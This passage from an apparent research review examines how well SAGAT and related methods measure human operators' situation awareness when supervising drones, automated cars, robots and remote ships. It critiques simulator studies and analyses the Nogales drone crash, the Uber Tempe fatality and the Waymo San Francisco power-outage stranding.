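One solution is to measure recall with facts that the operator certainly knew. In the drone study, the job could require supervisors to read values aloud, such as the battery level of a drone they are about to redirect. If the simulation freezes soon afterwards, a query about that value tests only recall. In the example, calm supervisors would get 95 per cent of these queries right and stressed ones 80 per cent. Dividing their ordinary scores of 76 and 64 per cent by these figures gives 80 per cent awareness in both groups.

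The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 200 independent answers of each kind from the stressed group, the 80 per cent estimate would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. People also remember a value better after reading it aloud than after glancing at it, so their recall of ordinary facts is probably worse than this method suggests. The study would have to use values that supervisors read aloud in normal work, otherwise it would change how they pay attention.

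Another design applies stress separately to flying and answering. Some supervisors fly without added stress until the freeze, then learn that an examiner will review their answers with them and that they will lose money for mistakes. Because this stress begins after the freeze, any effect on their scores can't come from what they noticed while flying. The table shows the expected scores under each explanation, using the figures above.

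| While flying | While answering | Score if stress harms only recall | Score if stress harms only awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Calm | 76% | 76% |
| Calm | Stressed | 64% | 76% |
| Stressed | Calm | 76% | 64% |
| Stressed | Stressed | 64% | 64% |

The group that flies calmly and answers under stress is the most useful, because experimenters can add stress in a few seconds but can't remove it as quickly. Supervisors who fly under stress would need time to calm down before answering, and they might forget some of what they knew while they waited. Stress could also keep facts they noticed from reaching lasting memory. They would then score badly even after calming down, and the table would wrongly attribute the loss to awareness.

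Leaving the displays visible at some freezes and timing the answers would also help show whether recall explains the gap in scores between calm and stressed supervisors. If the gap disappears when the displays are visible, and both groups answer quickly, recall is the likely cause.

Brain measurements could eventually provide a check on situation awareness that doesn't depend on recall. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, recorded brain activity and SAGAT scores while people performed several monitoring and control tasks at once, at three levels of difficulty. But a brain signal chosen because it predicts SAGAT scores may partly predict memory, so it would need testing against another measure, such as whether operators act on the information.

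### The freeze stops the clock

SAGAT can also overestimate the situation awareness of operators under stress. The freeze gives them time to think and removes the time pressure that was disrupting their thinking, just as the experimenter starts to measure the effects of that pressure.

Suppose a supervisor has probability a of knowing an answer when the freeze begins and, if she doesn't know it, probability w of working it out during the freeze. Leaving memory aside, her expected score is a + (1 − a)w. If stress reduces awareness from 80 to 60 per cent and w is 0.5, calm supervisors score 90 per cent and stressed supervisors 80 per cent. The measured drop is 10 points, half the actual drop of 20.

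Impaired recall has the opposite effect. If calm supervisors recall 95 per cent of these answers and stressed ones 80 per cent, the scores become 85.5 and 64 per cent. The difference of 21.5 points is close to the true fall of 20 only because the two errors largely cancel. Queries about exact values, such as a distance from the wall, depend mostly on recall, so SAGAT will tend to exaggerate the effect of stress on them. Supervisors can more often answer queries about meaning and prediction by reasoning, so SAGAT will tend to understate the effect on those.

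How much a SAGAT freeze reduces stress depends on the stressor. Noise, an audience or the prospect of losing money can continue while the supervisor answers, but freezing the simulation removes the time pressure from a drifting drone. Experimenters could give her only a few seconds for each answer, but hurrying to complete a form is a different and probably milder kind of pressure.

A deadline is still useful for estimating how much the pause helps. Suppose operators are randomly given either five or thirty seconds to answer the most important query, and 60 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second answer correctly. The extra time raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. Some operators in the second group will have used it to work out the answer and others will have needed it to remember, but neither would have had the extra 25 seconds in a sixteen-second emergency.

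## Simulator studies of people supervising drones, vehicles and ships

Unlike the soldiers and Tetris players in the stress experiments, who were busy almost constantly, a drone supervisor may do nothing for half an hour and then have to take over a machine she has only been watching. Researchers have studied this change from watching to controlling in simulators since the 1990s, and some have used SAGAT to check what operators know when the automation can no longer handle the situation.

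### What people lose when a machine does the work

Endsley and Esin Kiris published the founding experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem in 1995. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to give advice or make decisions. Endsley and Kiris varied how much control the participants kept, and then the expert system failed. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and participants who had kept more control lost less awareness.

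Endsley and Kiris considered whether the loss came from people trusting the machine too much, no longer watching closely, or getting less feedback from the task. They thought the most likely reason was that people had gone from processing information actively to receiving it passively. A supervisor who plans the drones' routes herself has to compare each battery's charge with the distance home. If she only approves the computer's routes, she can read the same battery levels without working out whether each drone can get back.

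Designers need to know which explanation is right because an alarm can bring back a supervisor who has looked away, but does much less for one who has been looking at the right numbers without thinking about them. The experiment also does not show whether low awareness caused the slow decisions, because automation could have slowed them in another way, such as by giving people less practice at deciding.

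Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, compared designs that gave the computer different parts of a task. Automating the execution of chosen actions helped most while the automation worked, but operators who did not carry out any actions themselves recovered worse when it failed. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes an experiment by Marquez and Cummings in which people performed better with a path the computer proposed than with one they had chosen, but were significantly less aware of the situation. Onnasch and colleagues, who pooled earlier studies of automation, named this pattern the lumberjack effect ("the higher they are, the further they fall"). A designer who tested only routine performance would therefore tend to choose the system that leaves operators least prepared for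 a failure.

### Too little to do, then too much

While the drones are flying well, operators seldom gain anything by checking them, because nearly every check finds nothing wrong. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, link the out-of-the-loop problem to complacency, declining vigilance during long periods of monitoring, and mind wandering. All three can affect conscientious operators.

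When one of an operator's ten drones fails, she has to find out what it was doing, what has gone wrong and what she can do about it, while the other nine keep flying. She would already know some of this if she had been following the drone, so having little to do before the fault may leave her with more to do after it.

Average workload conceals this swing. Engineers often estimate how many machines one person can run with a ratio called fan-out:

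FO = AT / IT

AT is the average time between one machine's requests for attention, and IT is the average time the operator takes to handle one. For their drone study, Xu and colleagues estimated from trial runs that each drone would need attention every 263 seconds, for 24.8 seconds at a time. The ratio of AT to IT is 10.6, so one person should be able to run about ten drones.

Each drone takes up 9.4 per cent of the operator's time. Five drones take up 47 per cent, which leaves her idle more than half the time. But if faults come at random, there is more than a one-in-three chance that when one drone fails, she is busy with one of the other four. Ten drones take up 94 per cent, which leaves almost no spare time to catch up when two requests arrive together.

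Fan-out also assumes that the operator responds at once. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added the time that vehicles spend waiting for the operator. They note that earlier simulations had put the limit anywhere from 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. Including waiting time lowered their own predictions by up to 67 per cent. The main source of delay was loss of situation awareness, when a drone needs help and the operator hasn't realised it. Even with highly automated drones that needed the operator only for exceptions, these delays cut capacity by 36 per cent.

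If WT is the average wait, the ratio becomes AT / (IT + WT). With Xu and colleagues' figures, an average wait of 14 seconds lowers the limit by 36 per cent, from 10.6 drones to 6.8.

Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets. Performance and situation awareness were both worse with 16. Cummings and Guerlain proposed that performance starts to fall when operators are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. At 9.4 per cent per drone, an operator reaches that point with about seven drones, a similar number to the one above.

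Cummings and Guerlain found no significant relation between participants' SAGAT scores and their performance, although both got worse at 16 missiles. These findings are compatible because a heavier load can lower everyone's awareness and performance without making the most aware people the best performers. With 42 participants, the experiment could also reliably detect only correlations of about 0.42 or more, so it could easily have missed a modest one.

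Operators can also perform worse when they have too little to do. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, had 24 people monitor between three and nine simulated automated cars in a suburban setting modelled on Coventry, England. Their only job was to spot vehicles that needed help and pass them to another operator. Awareness was highest with five vehicles, and monitoring was best with five to seven. People could cope with nine for a short time. With three, they tended to micromanage and often handed over vehicles that needed no help.

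Participants never had to fix anything, so these figures apply to control rooms where different people watch and intervene. A person who did both would reach the limit sooner. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver*, a review of remote operation from Coventry University, reports that some companies nevertheless propose having one remote operator supervise more than 30 vehicles.

### Six pilots with five, ten and fifteen drones

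The study by Xu and colleagues is the closest to the case of the supervisor and her office tower. Six pilots inspected five simulated buildings in a city centre. Five of the pilots held a Singapore drone licence, and the sixth had eight years of experience but no licence. Each pilot wore a headset that showed a three-dimensional miniature of the buildings and drones, which Xu and colleagues call a sandtable, beside a flat map and a status board listing each drone's condition. The pilots had seven minutes to photograph as much as possible while keeping the fleet safe. Each flew three missions, with five, ten and fifteen drones, in an order that varied between pilots.

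The simulated loss of satellite signal worked much like the one in the running example. A drone's reported position could be up to three metres from its true position. When the uncertainty passed one metre, the system marked the signal as lost and the autopilot stopped until the pilot intervened. Pilots then used the miniature for a rough position and the camera for precise flying. These faults were less urgent than the one in that example, where the drone is eight metres from the glass with sixteen seconds to go, because the system was designed to keep a drone with a lost signal in place while the pilot dealt with another.

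The simulation froze three times in each mission: once in normal flight, once during a satellite-signal error, and once when such an error coincided with drones returning to land. During each freeze, the headset hid the interface, and the pilots answered three questions about the progress of the mission and three about the state of the drones. For example, they had to report how many drones had stopped, why, and how many more would probably stop within a minute.

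| Average across six pilots | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission progress: perception | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Mission progress: comprehension | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Mission progress: projection | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Drone status: perception | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Drone status: comprehension | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Drone status: projection | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
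| Self-rated awareness (SART) | 7.67 | 6.10 | 4.83 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Photo points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The questions about drone status are the ones that matter in an emergency, and the SAGAT scores on them fit poorly with Xu and colleagues' conclusion that pilots keep their awareness with up to ten drones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average across the three levels of awareness fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten, and then only slightly further, to 0.61 with fifteen. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere in the paper by placing the saturation point between five and ten drones.

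When pilots were asked which buildings had drones working on them, their scores rose with fleet size, which Xu and colleagues credit to the display. But with more drones, the correct answer is more often all five buildings. If each drone were equally likely to be at any of the five, a pilot who always named them all would score 0.67 on average with five drones, 0.89 with ten and 0.96 with fifteen. The pilots scored 0.65, 0.74 and 0.80, so the rise may reflect an easier question more than better awareness.

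The projection scores have a different weakness, because Xu and colleagues marked a prediction as right or wrong according to whether it fitted the reason the pilot gave for it. A pilot with an outdated picture could earn the point for a false prediction by giving a coherent reason. These scores therefore reflect the pilots' reasoning more than their knowledge of what was about to happen.

Blanking the screen may have exaggerated the decline, because the status board showed which drones had stopped, and a pilot with fifteen drones had good reason to check the board rather than memorize that information.

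The pilots did change how they worked, which is some evidence that the difficulty was real. With five drones, they rerouted individual drones to finish buildings sooner, but with fifteen, most let the autopilot fly and stepped in only after an alert. One pilot described repeatedly going through a mental checklist, from the drones' spacing to their batteries. This pilot considered five drones comfortable and ten a stretch, and added, "15 I only do in a simulator." Another placed his own route points before take-off to avoid chaos later.

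Waiting for alerts is sensible when there are too many drones to follow, but it leaves the operator with the poor situation awareness that Endsley and Kiris warned about. When the alert comes, the operator knows that drone 4 has lost its signal but not where it was heading, how close it was to a wall or which drones were nearby.

Coverage per drone also fell with fifteen drones. The pilots' loss of awareness may have caused this, but so may a shortage of photo points. The five buildings had 532 points, and fifteen drones covered about 480 of them, or 90 per cent, which left little for each drone to do towards the end.

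Two features of the design limit what the study can show about emergencies. Xu and colleagues averaged the scores over the three freezes, so the scores don't show whether the pilots knew less during a signal error than in normal flight. The number of errors also rose with the number of drones. At 0.4 errors per drone in each mission, a fleet of five would have about two errors and a fleet of fifteen about six. Larger real fleets would also have more errors, but the study can't separate the burden of watching more drones from that of handling more errors.

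### Hazards from the ground and the air

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared supervising a car with supervising a drone. At Cranfield University in England, 18 students and research staff watched the view from one automated vehicle on three large monitors. After about ten seconds, a tone sounded and up to three other vehicles closed in. In the drone version, these vehicles started about 50 metres away and flew at 15 metres per second, so they arrived in just over three seconds.

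Participants pressed a key when they felt ready and reported how many intruders there had been, where they came from and in what order, and they did not have to avoid anything. They then rated their awareness with SART and their workload with NASA-TLX. Each person did this with only the cameras, with only a vest that vibrated on the side of the approaching hazard (the screens were off), and with both.

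| | Car | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated awareness, cameras only | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| Self-rated awareness, vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Self-rated awareness, both | 25.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, cameras only | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Workload, vest only | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Workload, both | 4.8 | 5.8 |

People rated their awareness significantly lower and their workload significantly higher with the drone than with the car. They also felt that the drone demanded more of their attention and that they understood less. But the drone had fourteen possible sources of danger on three levels, while the car had eight on one level. A drone with fewer neighbours might have been no harder to supervise than the car.

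Wang and colleagues considered SAGAT impractical for such short trials because a freeze would disrupt the task. That is a good reason not to freeze and resume a ten-second event, but a trial could still be frozen once and ended there. Their participants in effect answered SAGAT-like questions at the end of every trial. The simulator held the correct number, direction and order of the intruders, so these answers could have been scored for accuracy, but Wang and colleagues analysed only the ratings.

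The omission matters most for the vest. With the cameras off, participants could not see the road or the sky, yet they rated their awareness higher than when they had four camera views. They may actually have located the intruders better, or they may have found a few clear vibrations easier to deal with and mistaken that ease for awareness. Their reports of where the intruders came from could have distinguished between these explanations.

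Ratings of workload and of demand on attention were positively correlated in all six conditions, with coefficients from 0.55 to 0.90. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a stable link between awareness and workload, but earlier analyses that they cite suggest the two questionnaires may measure much the same thing.

### Three seconds to take over a car

*Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) reports a driving-simulator study of fifteen licensed drivers. They sat at the console of a surgical robot that the researchers had fitted with a steering wheel and pedals. The console shows its picture only when the user's head is in the right place. While the simulated car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds, participants kept their heads out of the console and typed a text message. Then an alarm sounded and they had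 to take control.

In two of the four drives, a pedestrian had stepped out from behind a vending machine, and the car would reach him in three seconds. In the other two, the alarm was false and the pedestrian was on the pavement. Participants knew they would be penalised for braking unnecessarily, so they had to understand the scene and not merely react to the alarm. In one drive of each type, there was also an oncoming car.

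After the alarm, the drivers took 2.7 to 2.8 seconds on average to touch the controls. The pedestrian was three seconds away when the alarm sounded, so they had almost no time left to steer or brake. Collisions were frequent, mostly with the kerb. Takeover time was not significantly related to collisions or to awareness.

After each drive, the drivers answered questions about the scene, and their answers gave the awareness scores. Those who had avoided a collision scored 3.9 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had collided, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.078). In each of the last two drives, awareness and collisions were strongly correlated, at −0.60 and −0.55. With 15 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first correlation runs from −0.85 to −0.12, so the true relation could be very strong or nearly absent.

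The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because hitting the kerb may make a driver forget where the bus stop was. SAGAT avoids this problem by stopping the simulation to ask questions before the outcome, whereas Levendovics and colleagues asked afterwards.

They concluded that comprehension (Level 2) determines how well a driver takes over and that perception (Level 1) is not enough. Their questions hardly test this. Drivers had to recall the colour of the pedestrian's trousers, what stood on the left of the road and whether any traffic was coming, all matters of perception. Only the question about what had caused the emergency clearly required drivers to interpret what they saw.

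Average awareness scores rose over the four drives, which Levendovics and colleagues attributed to learning. But all four drives ended at the same place, so by the third the drivers had seen the houses and the road before. The questions also changed between drives. In the first, 40 per cent remembered the colour of the trousers. In the last, 93 per cent correctly answered that there was no oncoming traffic, which half would have got right by guessing.

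### Robots that stop and wait for help

Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025) used SAGAT with a much larger group in *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*. Sixty-six volunteers, with an average age of 24, each supervised two simulated ground robots on a search mission over rough terrain. At some obstacles the robots continued on their own, and at others they slowed down and let the operator choose whether to drive. At the most serious obstacles they stopped and requested help. Between these events, participants counted objects in photographs, which kept them from watching the robots continuously. Once in each trial, both robots needed attention at the same time.

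Each trial had five pauses at set points, with three questions about each robot, for a maximum score of 30. The experiment tested training methods. Between two trials, participants reviewed their own performance through a new replay tool, a screen recording or a spoken account. The average SAGAT score rose from 22 to 24, which was borderline significant, and the type of review made no significant difference. Every group did a review, so practice alone could explain the rise.

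The statistics probably understate the gain. Dallas and colleagues describe a paired test, which compares each person with themselves and would have 65 degrees of freedom for 66 people. They report 130, which is the number for a comparison of two separate groups of 66. That kind of test is usually less sensitive to a consistent improvement.

The study shows that researchers can put five SAGAT pauses in a supervision task and get usable scores from dozens of people. It is less informative about emergencies, because a robot that stops and asks for help can wait. It also averages the results into one score per trial, so a participant who knew everything about both robots except at the moment when both needed attention could score 24 out of 30, the same as someone who was slightly unsure throughout.

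### Driving by video link

A remote driver takes over a car from an office, often without having watched it beforehand. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, list what the driver cannot feel, such as the car's speed, the slope of the road and the weight of the load. The driver may also not hear a failing engine, there may be blind spots between the cameras, and the connection can drop. They recommend that SAGAT queries cover these things and the quality of the video link, many of which queries written for ordinary driving would leave out.

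Linkov and Vanžura also point out that nobody can freeze traffic on a public road, so SAGAT is limited to simulators and closed circuits. They found conflicting results on whether one person can safely operate several vehicles. One study suggested that awareness might fall, and another by some of the same researchers found no significant decrease.

Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, doubt that researchers should write the queries in advance, because a fixed list limits what people can show. Someone may be aware of the weather throughout but get no credit because no question covers it. The researchers still stopped the scene before asking questions, as in SAGAT, but replaced the list with two open questions. Ten drivers recruited online watched eight short videos of real roads and, after each one, said aloud what was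 happening and what would happen next.

Participants' answers mixed comprehension and prediction, and Mutzenich and colleagues concluded that people build the levels of situation awareness together, not in sequence. The mixing may reflect how people talk more than how they think, because people seldom describe events in the order they understood them. In a preliminary run, participants had not known what to say and had left out a great deal, so Mutzenich and colleagues added an example. Omissions in answers to open questions are therefore hard to interpret. A remote driver who does not mention a cyclist may have missed him or thought him too obvious to mention.

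The videos also showed no emergencies, and the participants controlled nothing. *Design, Implementation and Evaluation of an Immersive Teleoperation Interface* (Bouzón, Pascual and colleagues, 2025) simulated emergencies in which people operated a vehicle through a virtual-reality headset with sound and vibration. This preliminary study recorded task success, collisions, reaction times and questionnaire answers. These measures can show whether people handled the vehicle well and liked the system, but not what they knew during the emergency.

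### Ships, where there is time to ask

Researchers have more time with ships. Two ships four nautical miles apart that head straight for each other, each at 12 knots, will meet in ten minutes. A randomly timed freeze can fall within an emergency of that length, so SAGAT ought to suit remote ship operation about as well as it suits nuclear control rooms.

But operators on shore often work in teams, which changes what researchers need to measure. Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, reviewed 51 publications from 2010 to 2025 and found that the field is moving from studying what individuals know towards studying how people and equipment exchange information. Suppose one operator watches the radar and another the engines. A SAGAT query might show that the engine operator does not know about a nearby ship, but it can't show whether her colleague will tell her in time,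 which would make this no problem, or assumes that she already knows, which would make it a serious one.

One alternative Josten describes is to count how often teammates successfully pass each other critical information. These counts correlated strongly with awareness and mission success. They can show that a message arrived but not whether the listener understood it, so Josten treats talk as evidence of shared thinking only when it changes what the team understands or does. He lists reliable measurement among the field's unsolved problems and wants researchers to validate their methods in real operations.

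### How close each study came to an emergency

| Study | People tested | Source of pressure | When researchers tested awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 6 drone pilots | Seven-minute limit and signal errors | At freezes in normal flight and during errors |
| Cummings and Guerlain | 42 Navy personnel | Up to 16 missiles to redirect | With SAGAT queries |
| Wang and colleagues | 18 students and research staff | Fast intruders, but no action to take | After each trial, with ratings |
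| Dallas and colleagues | 66 volunteers | A side task and robots that could wait | At five set pauses per trial |
| Levendovics and colleagues | 15 licensed drivers | Three seconds to avoid a pedestrian | After each drive |
| Mutzenich and colleagues | 10 licensed drivers | None | After each video |

The studies with the most realistic operators are generally not the ones with the most participants. Xu and colleagues recruited professional drone pilots but could find only six. Dallas and colleagues had eleven times as many participants, but these were young volunteers who learned the job that day. The missile experiment had a fair number of participants with military experience, although redirecting missiles is a narrower job than supervising a mixed fleet.

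Participants faced severe time pressure only in the handover study, where they answered questions only after the drive. Xu and colleagues asked questions during the faults, but their drones usually didn't need an immediate response. Both research teams suspected that participants took the danger less seriously because they knew it was simulated. Neither team measured stress, so they can't tell whether their participants were stressed.

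Xu and colleagues could easily improve their analysis by separating the scores by freeze, since they must already have the data. But six pilots flying three missions each give 18 answers per question in normal flight and 36 during signal errors. If the pilots got 85 per cent right in normal flight, their score would have to fall to about 48 per cent during errors for the study to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop, assuming every answer is independent.

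A licensing test might frighten pilots, but recruiting more of them would not. Candidates for Singapore's drone licence, which five of the six pilots held, already have to show that they can fly smoothly without satellite positioning and carry out emergency procedures. Researchers could simulate that test and freeze it once, when the satellite signal is lost.

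## Accident investigations and incident reports

Accidents involve real stakes and follow weeks of uneventful shifts, conditions that experiments can't reproduce. But investigators can't freeze an accident to question the operator, so they reconstruct what the operator knew from logs, video and interviews, already knowing the outcome. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has done this for the crash of a border-patrol drone and for a death caused by a self-driving test car. A third case, a San Francisco power cut that stranded robotaxis, has no independent report, only accounts by the company and the city.

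### The wrong lever near Nogales

In the early hours of 25 April 2006, a pilot was flying a Predator B drone along the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection. He sat at one of two nearly identical consoles in a ground station at an Arizona airfield, and a border agent at the other ran the drone's camera. Each console had a lever whose function depended on whether that console was flying the aircraft. On the pilot's console, the forward position fed fuel to the engine and the middle position cut it off. On the camera console, the corresponding lever controlled the camera's iris and usually stood in the middle.

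The pilot's screen went blank, then came back with frozen data, so he decided to fly from the camera console. The checklist required him to match the levers first and to have a pilot in each seat. He told investigators that he was in a "hurry" and did not use the checklist. The times below come from the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), and the last column is based on what the pilot and a technician said afterwards.

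| Time | What happened | What the pilot apparently believed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 03:32:57 | The first console's data froze | The console had locked up, which was correct |
| 03:32:57 | Control passed to the second console, whose lever closed the fuel valve | The drone would fly on as before |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appeared on a lower screen | The drone was losing height for some unknown reason |
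| 03:33:15 | The camera picture disappeared | The second console had locked up too |
| 03:35:03 | All data from the drone stopped | The drone would climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course until contact returned |
| About 03:40 | He told air traffic controllers that he had lost the link | He did not know where the drone was |
| About 03:50 | The drone hit a hillside | |

The data probably stopped because the technician had switched off the ground transmitter at the pilot's request, which was supposed to trigger the drone's automatic routine for lost contact. Without an engine, the drone could only glide, and it soon dropped below the horizon of the ground antenna.

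The pilot missed, or could not make sense of, a warning that appeared four seconds after the switch. The display was little help. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the drone's owner, explains that engine data normally appear on the pilot's upper screen and turn red when something is wrong. The second console did not show them there because a camera operator does not need them. The warning appeared on the lower screen among several others, in no order of priority. Every fault triggered the same tone, and the technician who heard it thought the drone had lost its satellite link.

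The pilot perceived that the drone was losing height but misunderstood why, which is a Level 2 error. Crews had logged 16 console lockups since December, two of them just before this flight took off, so another frozen console was the familiar explanation. He also had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose consoles have no such lever to match, and only 27 on the Predator B. He then read each new sign as more of the same fault, which fits Endsley's description of representational error well.

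The prediction (Level 3) made by the pilot flying the drone failed as a result, though it would probably have been wrong even with the engine running. The pilot who had set up the mission hours earlier had entered an initial altitude of 9,000 feet for the lost-contact routine, so even a working drone would have descended first. The air traffic controllers also expected it at 15,000 feet, where it had flown before. The second console was working normally, and the NTSB thought the pilot flying the drone should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly, but he lost that chance when he cut the link.

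During the emergency, the border agent got up and left the control room. The technician, who should have been acting as co-pilot, went to the back to record what had failed on the first console. The pilot was allowed to fly this drone only with an instructor present, but the instructor was in a hangar across the ramp, and the pilot called him on a mobile phone. Few simulator studies would include these events, and leaving them out removes several of the things that made this emergency hard.

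### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's only operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) compares the car's records with video of her face.

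| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman 107 metres ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards her past movement at each switch | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision and holds back the brakes for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
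| 1.0 | Brakes still held back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and a gentle slowdown begins | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

In the Uber crash, the operator's situation awareness failed at perception (Level 1), since she could not understand or predict the movements of a pedestrian she had not seen. A tablet showed the route and the car's position but no message that needed her attention. The software tracked an object for more than four seconds without alerting her. When it recognised the emergency, it gave no alert for another second, because Uber feared false alarms and was relying on her to step in. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision system during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system would have warned her 2.5 seconds before impact, and its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

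Phone records show the operator's account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet, but its log shows she had not touched it. She had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road some 23 minutes earlier, and nothing had happened. She had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. Volunteers who know a researcher is watching are unlikely to put on a television show, so experiments on the out-of-the-loop problem, like Endsley and Kiris's, probably understate how inattentive operators can become in a real job.

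The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and begin to respond. Its shorter figure starts 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of a curve 74 metres from the woman's path, and subtracts the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop. That is cautious, because a braking car covers ground ever more slowly. From 19.7 metres per second, with the braking that police measured on that road, the stopping distance is

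d = v² / 2a = 19.7² / (2 × 9.03) = 21.5 metres

The operator had 52.5 metres at full speed, or 2.7 seconds, before she had to brake. The distracted drivers studied by Levendovics and colleagues needed about that long just to touch the controls. An operator who looked up as the car left the curve might therefore have slowed the car without stopping it in time. An operator who was already watching the road had a much better chance of stopping.

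### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless robotaxis had to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars are designed to treat such a junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explained that these staff answer the car's question but do not take control.

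The trouble built up over hours. A Waymo director later testified that the cars mostly crossed without help in the early stages, according to The Voice of San Francisco. By evening, requests for help were arriving faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood in the road while they waited. Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It eventually paused the service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

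The same surge hindered the people trying to clear the streets. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one was on hold for 53 minutes. San Francisco's agencies reported to the state regulator three events in which the cars directly affected the fire department's response, and acknowledged that their records were incomplete.

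The number of stranded cars is uncertain. Local News Matters put it at more than 1,500, but Waymo told the regulator that only 829 of its cars had been in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The larger figure probably counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the company was still refusing to give regulators a figure or a timeline.

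None of these accounts records what the remote staff understood, so we cannot conclude from them that anyone lost awareness. According to Waymo, as reported in TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, staff see live and recorded views from a car's cameras and a three-dimensional map of what its sensors detect. That may be all they need to judge whether one car can cross one junction, provided the pictures arrive, but the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks.

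The cars could get stuck even if staff answered every request correctly. Suppose 20 staff each handle one request a minute, and the cars send 25 a minute. The backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next request will wait 15 minutes for an answer that takes one minute to give. The queue stops growing only when so many cars have stopped that few are left to send requests. The 20 staff could still get perfect scores on any test of their awareness of their own junctions.

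If awareness failed anywhere, it was awareness of the fleet as a whole. Someone had to see that hundreds of separate questions had one cause and predict that they would multiply while the power stayed off. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to release them in a particular order. That is hard to do if the system presents each car as a separate problem. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure".

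Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transport authority. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that the supervisors doubted its promised changes were enough. Waymo can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars need not send a request about each dark traffic light, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also shifts the demand for situation awareness to whoever decides that an outage is regional and sends the message. That person will need to understand the situation early, while most cars can still handle the outage.

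### What pilots report about their own errors

Three cases can't show which failures are common, so researchers have turned to large collections of reports. The most cited analysis is Debra Jones and Mica Endsley's *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (1996). They searched NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System database for reports that used the term "situational awareness" and sorted the 262 errors they found by the level of awareness that had failed.

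| Level | Share of errors | Main types |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (Level 1) | 76% | Information present but not attended to (35%), unavailable (13%), hard to detect (11%), misperceived (9%), forgotten (8%) |
| Comprehension (Level 2) | 20% | Missing or wrong mental model, too much reliance on default values |
| Projection (Level 3) | 3% | Mostly unclassified, some over-projection of current trends |

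The most common type of error was failing to attend to information that was in front of the pilots. Adding more information to a display won't help with errors like these, and may make them more frequent. The Tempe operator fits this type exactly. The Nogales pilot fits it less well because his warning was present but hard to pick out, so a coder could classify his error as "hard to detect" instead.

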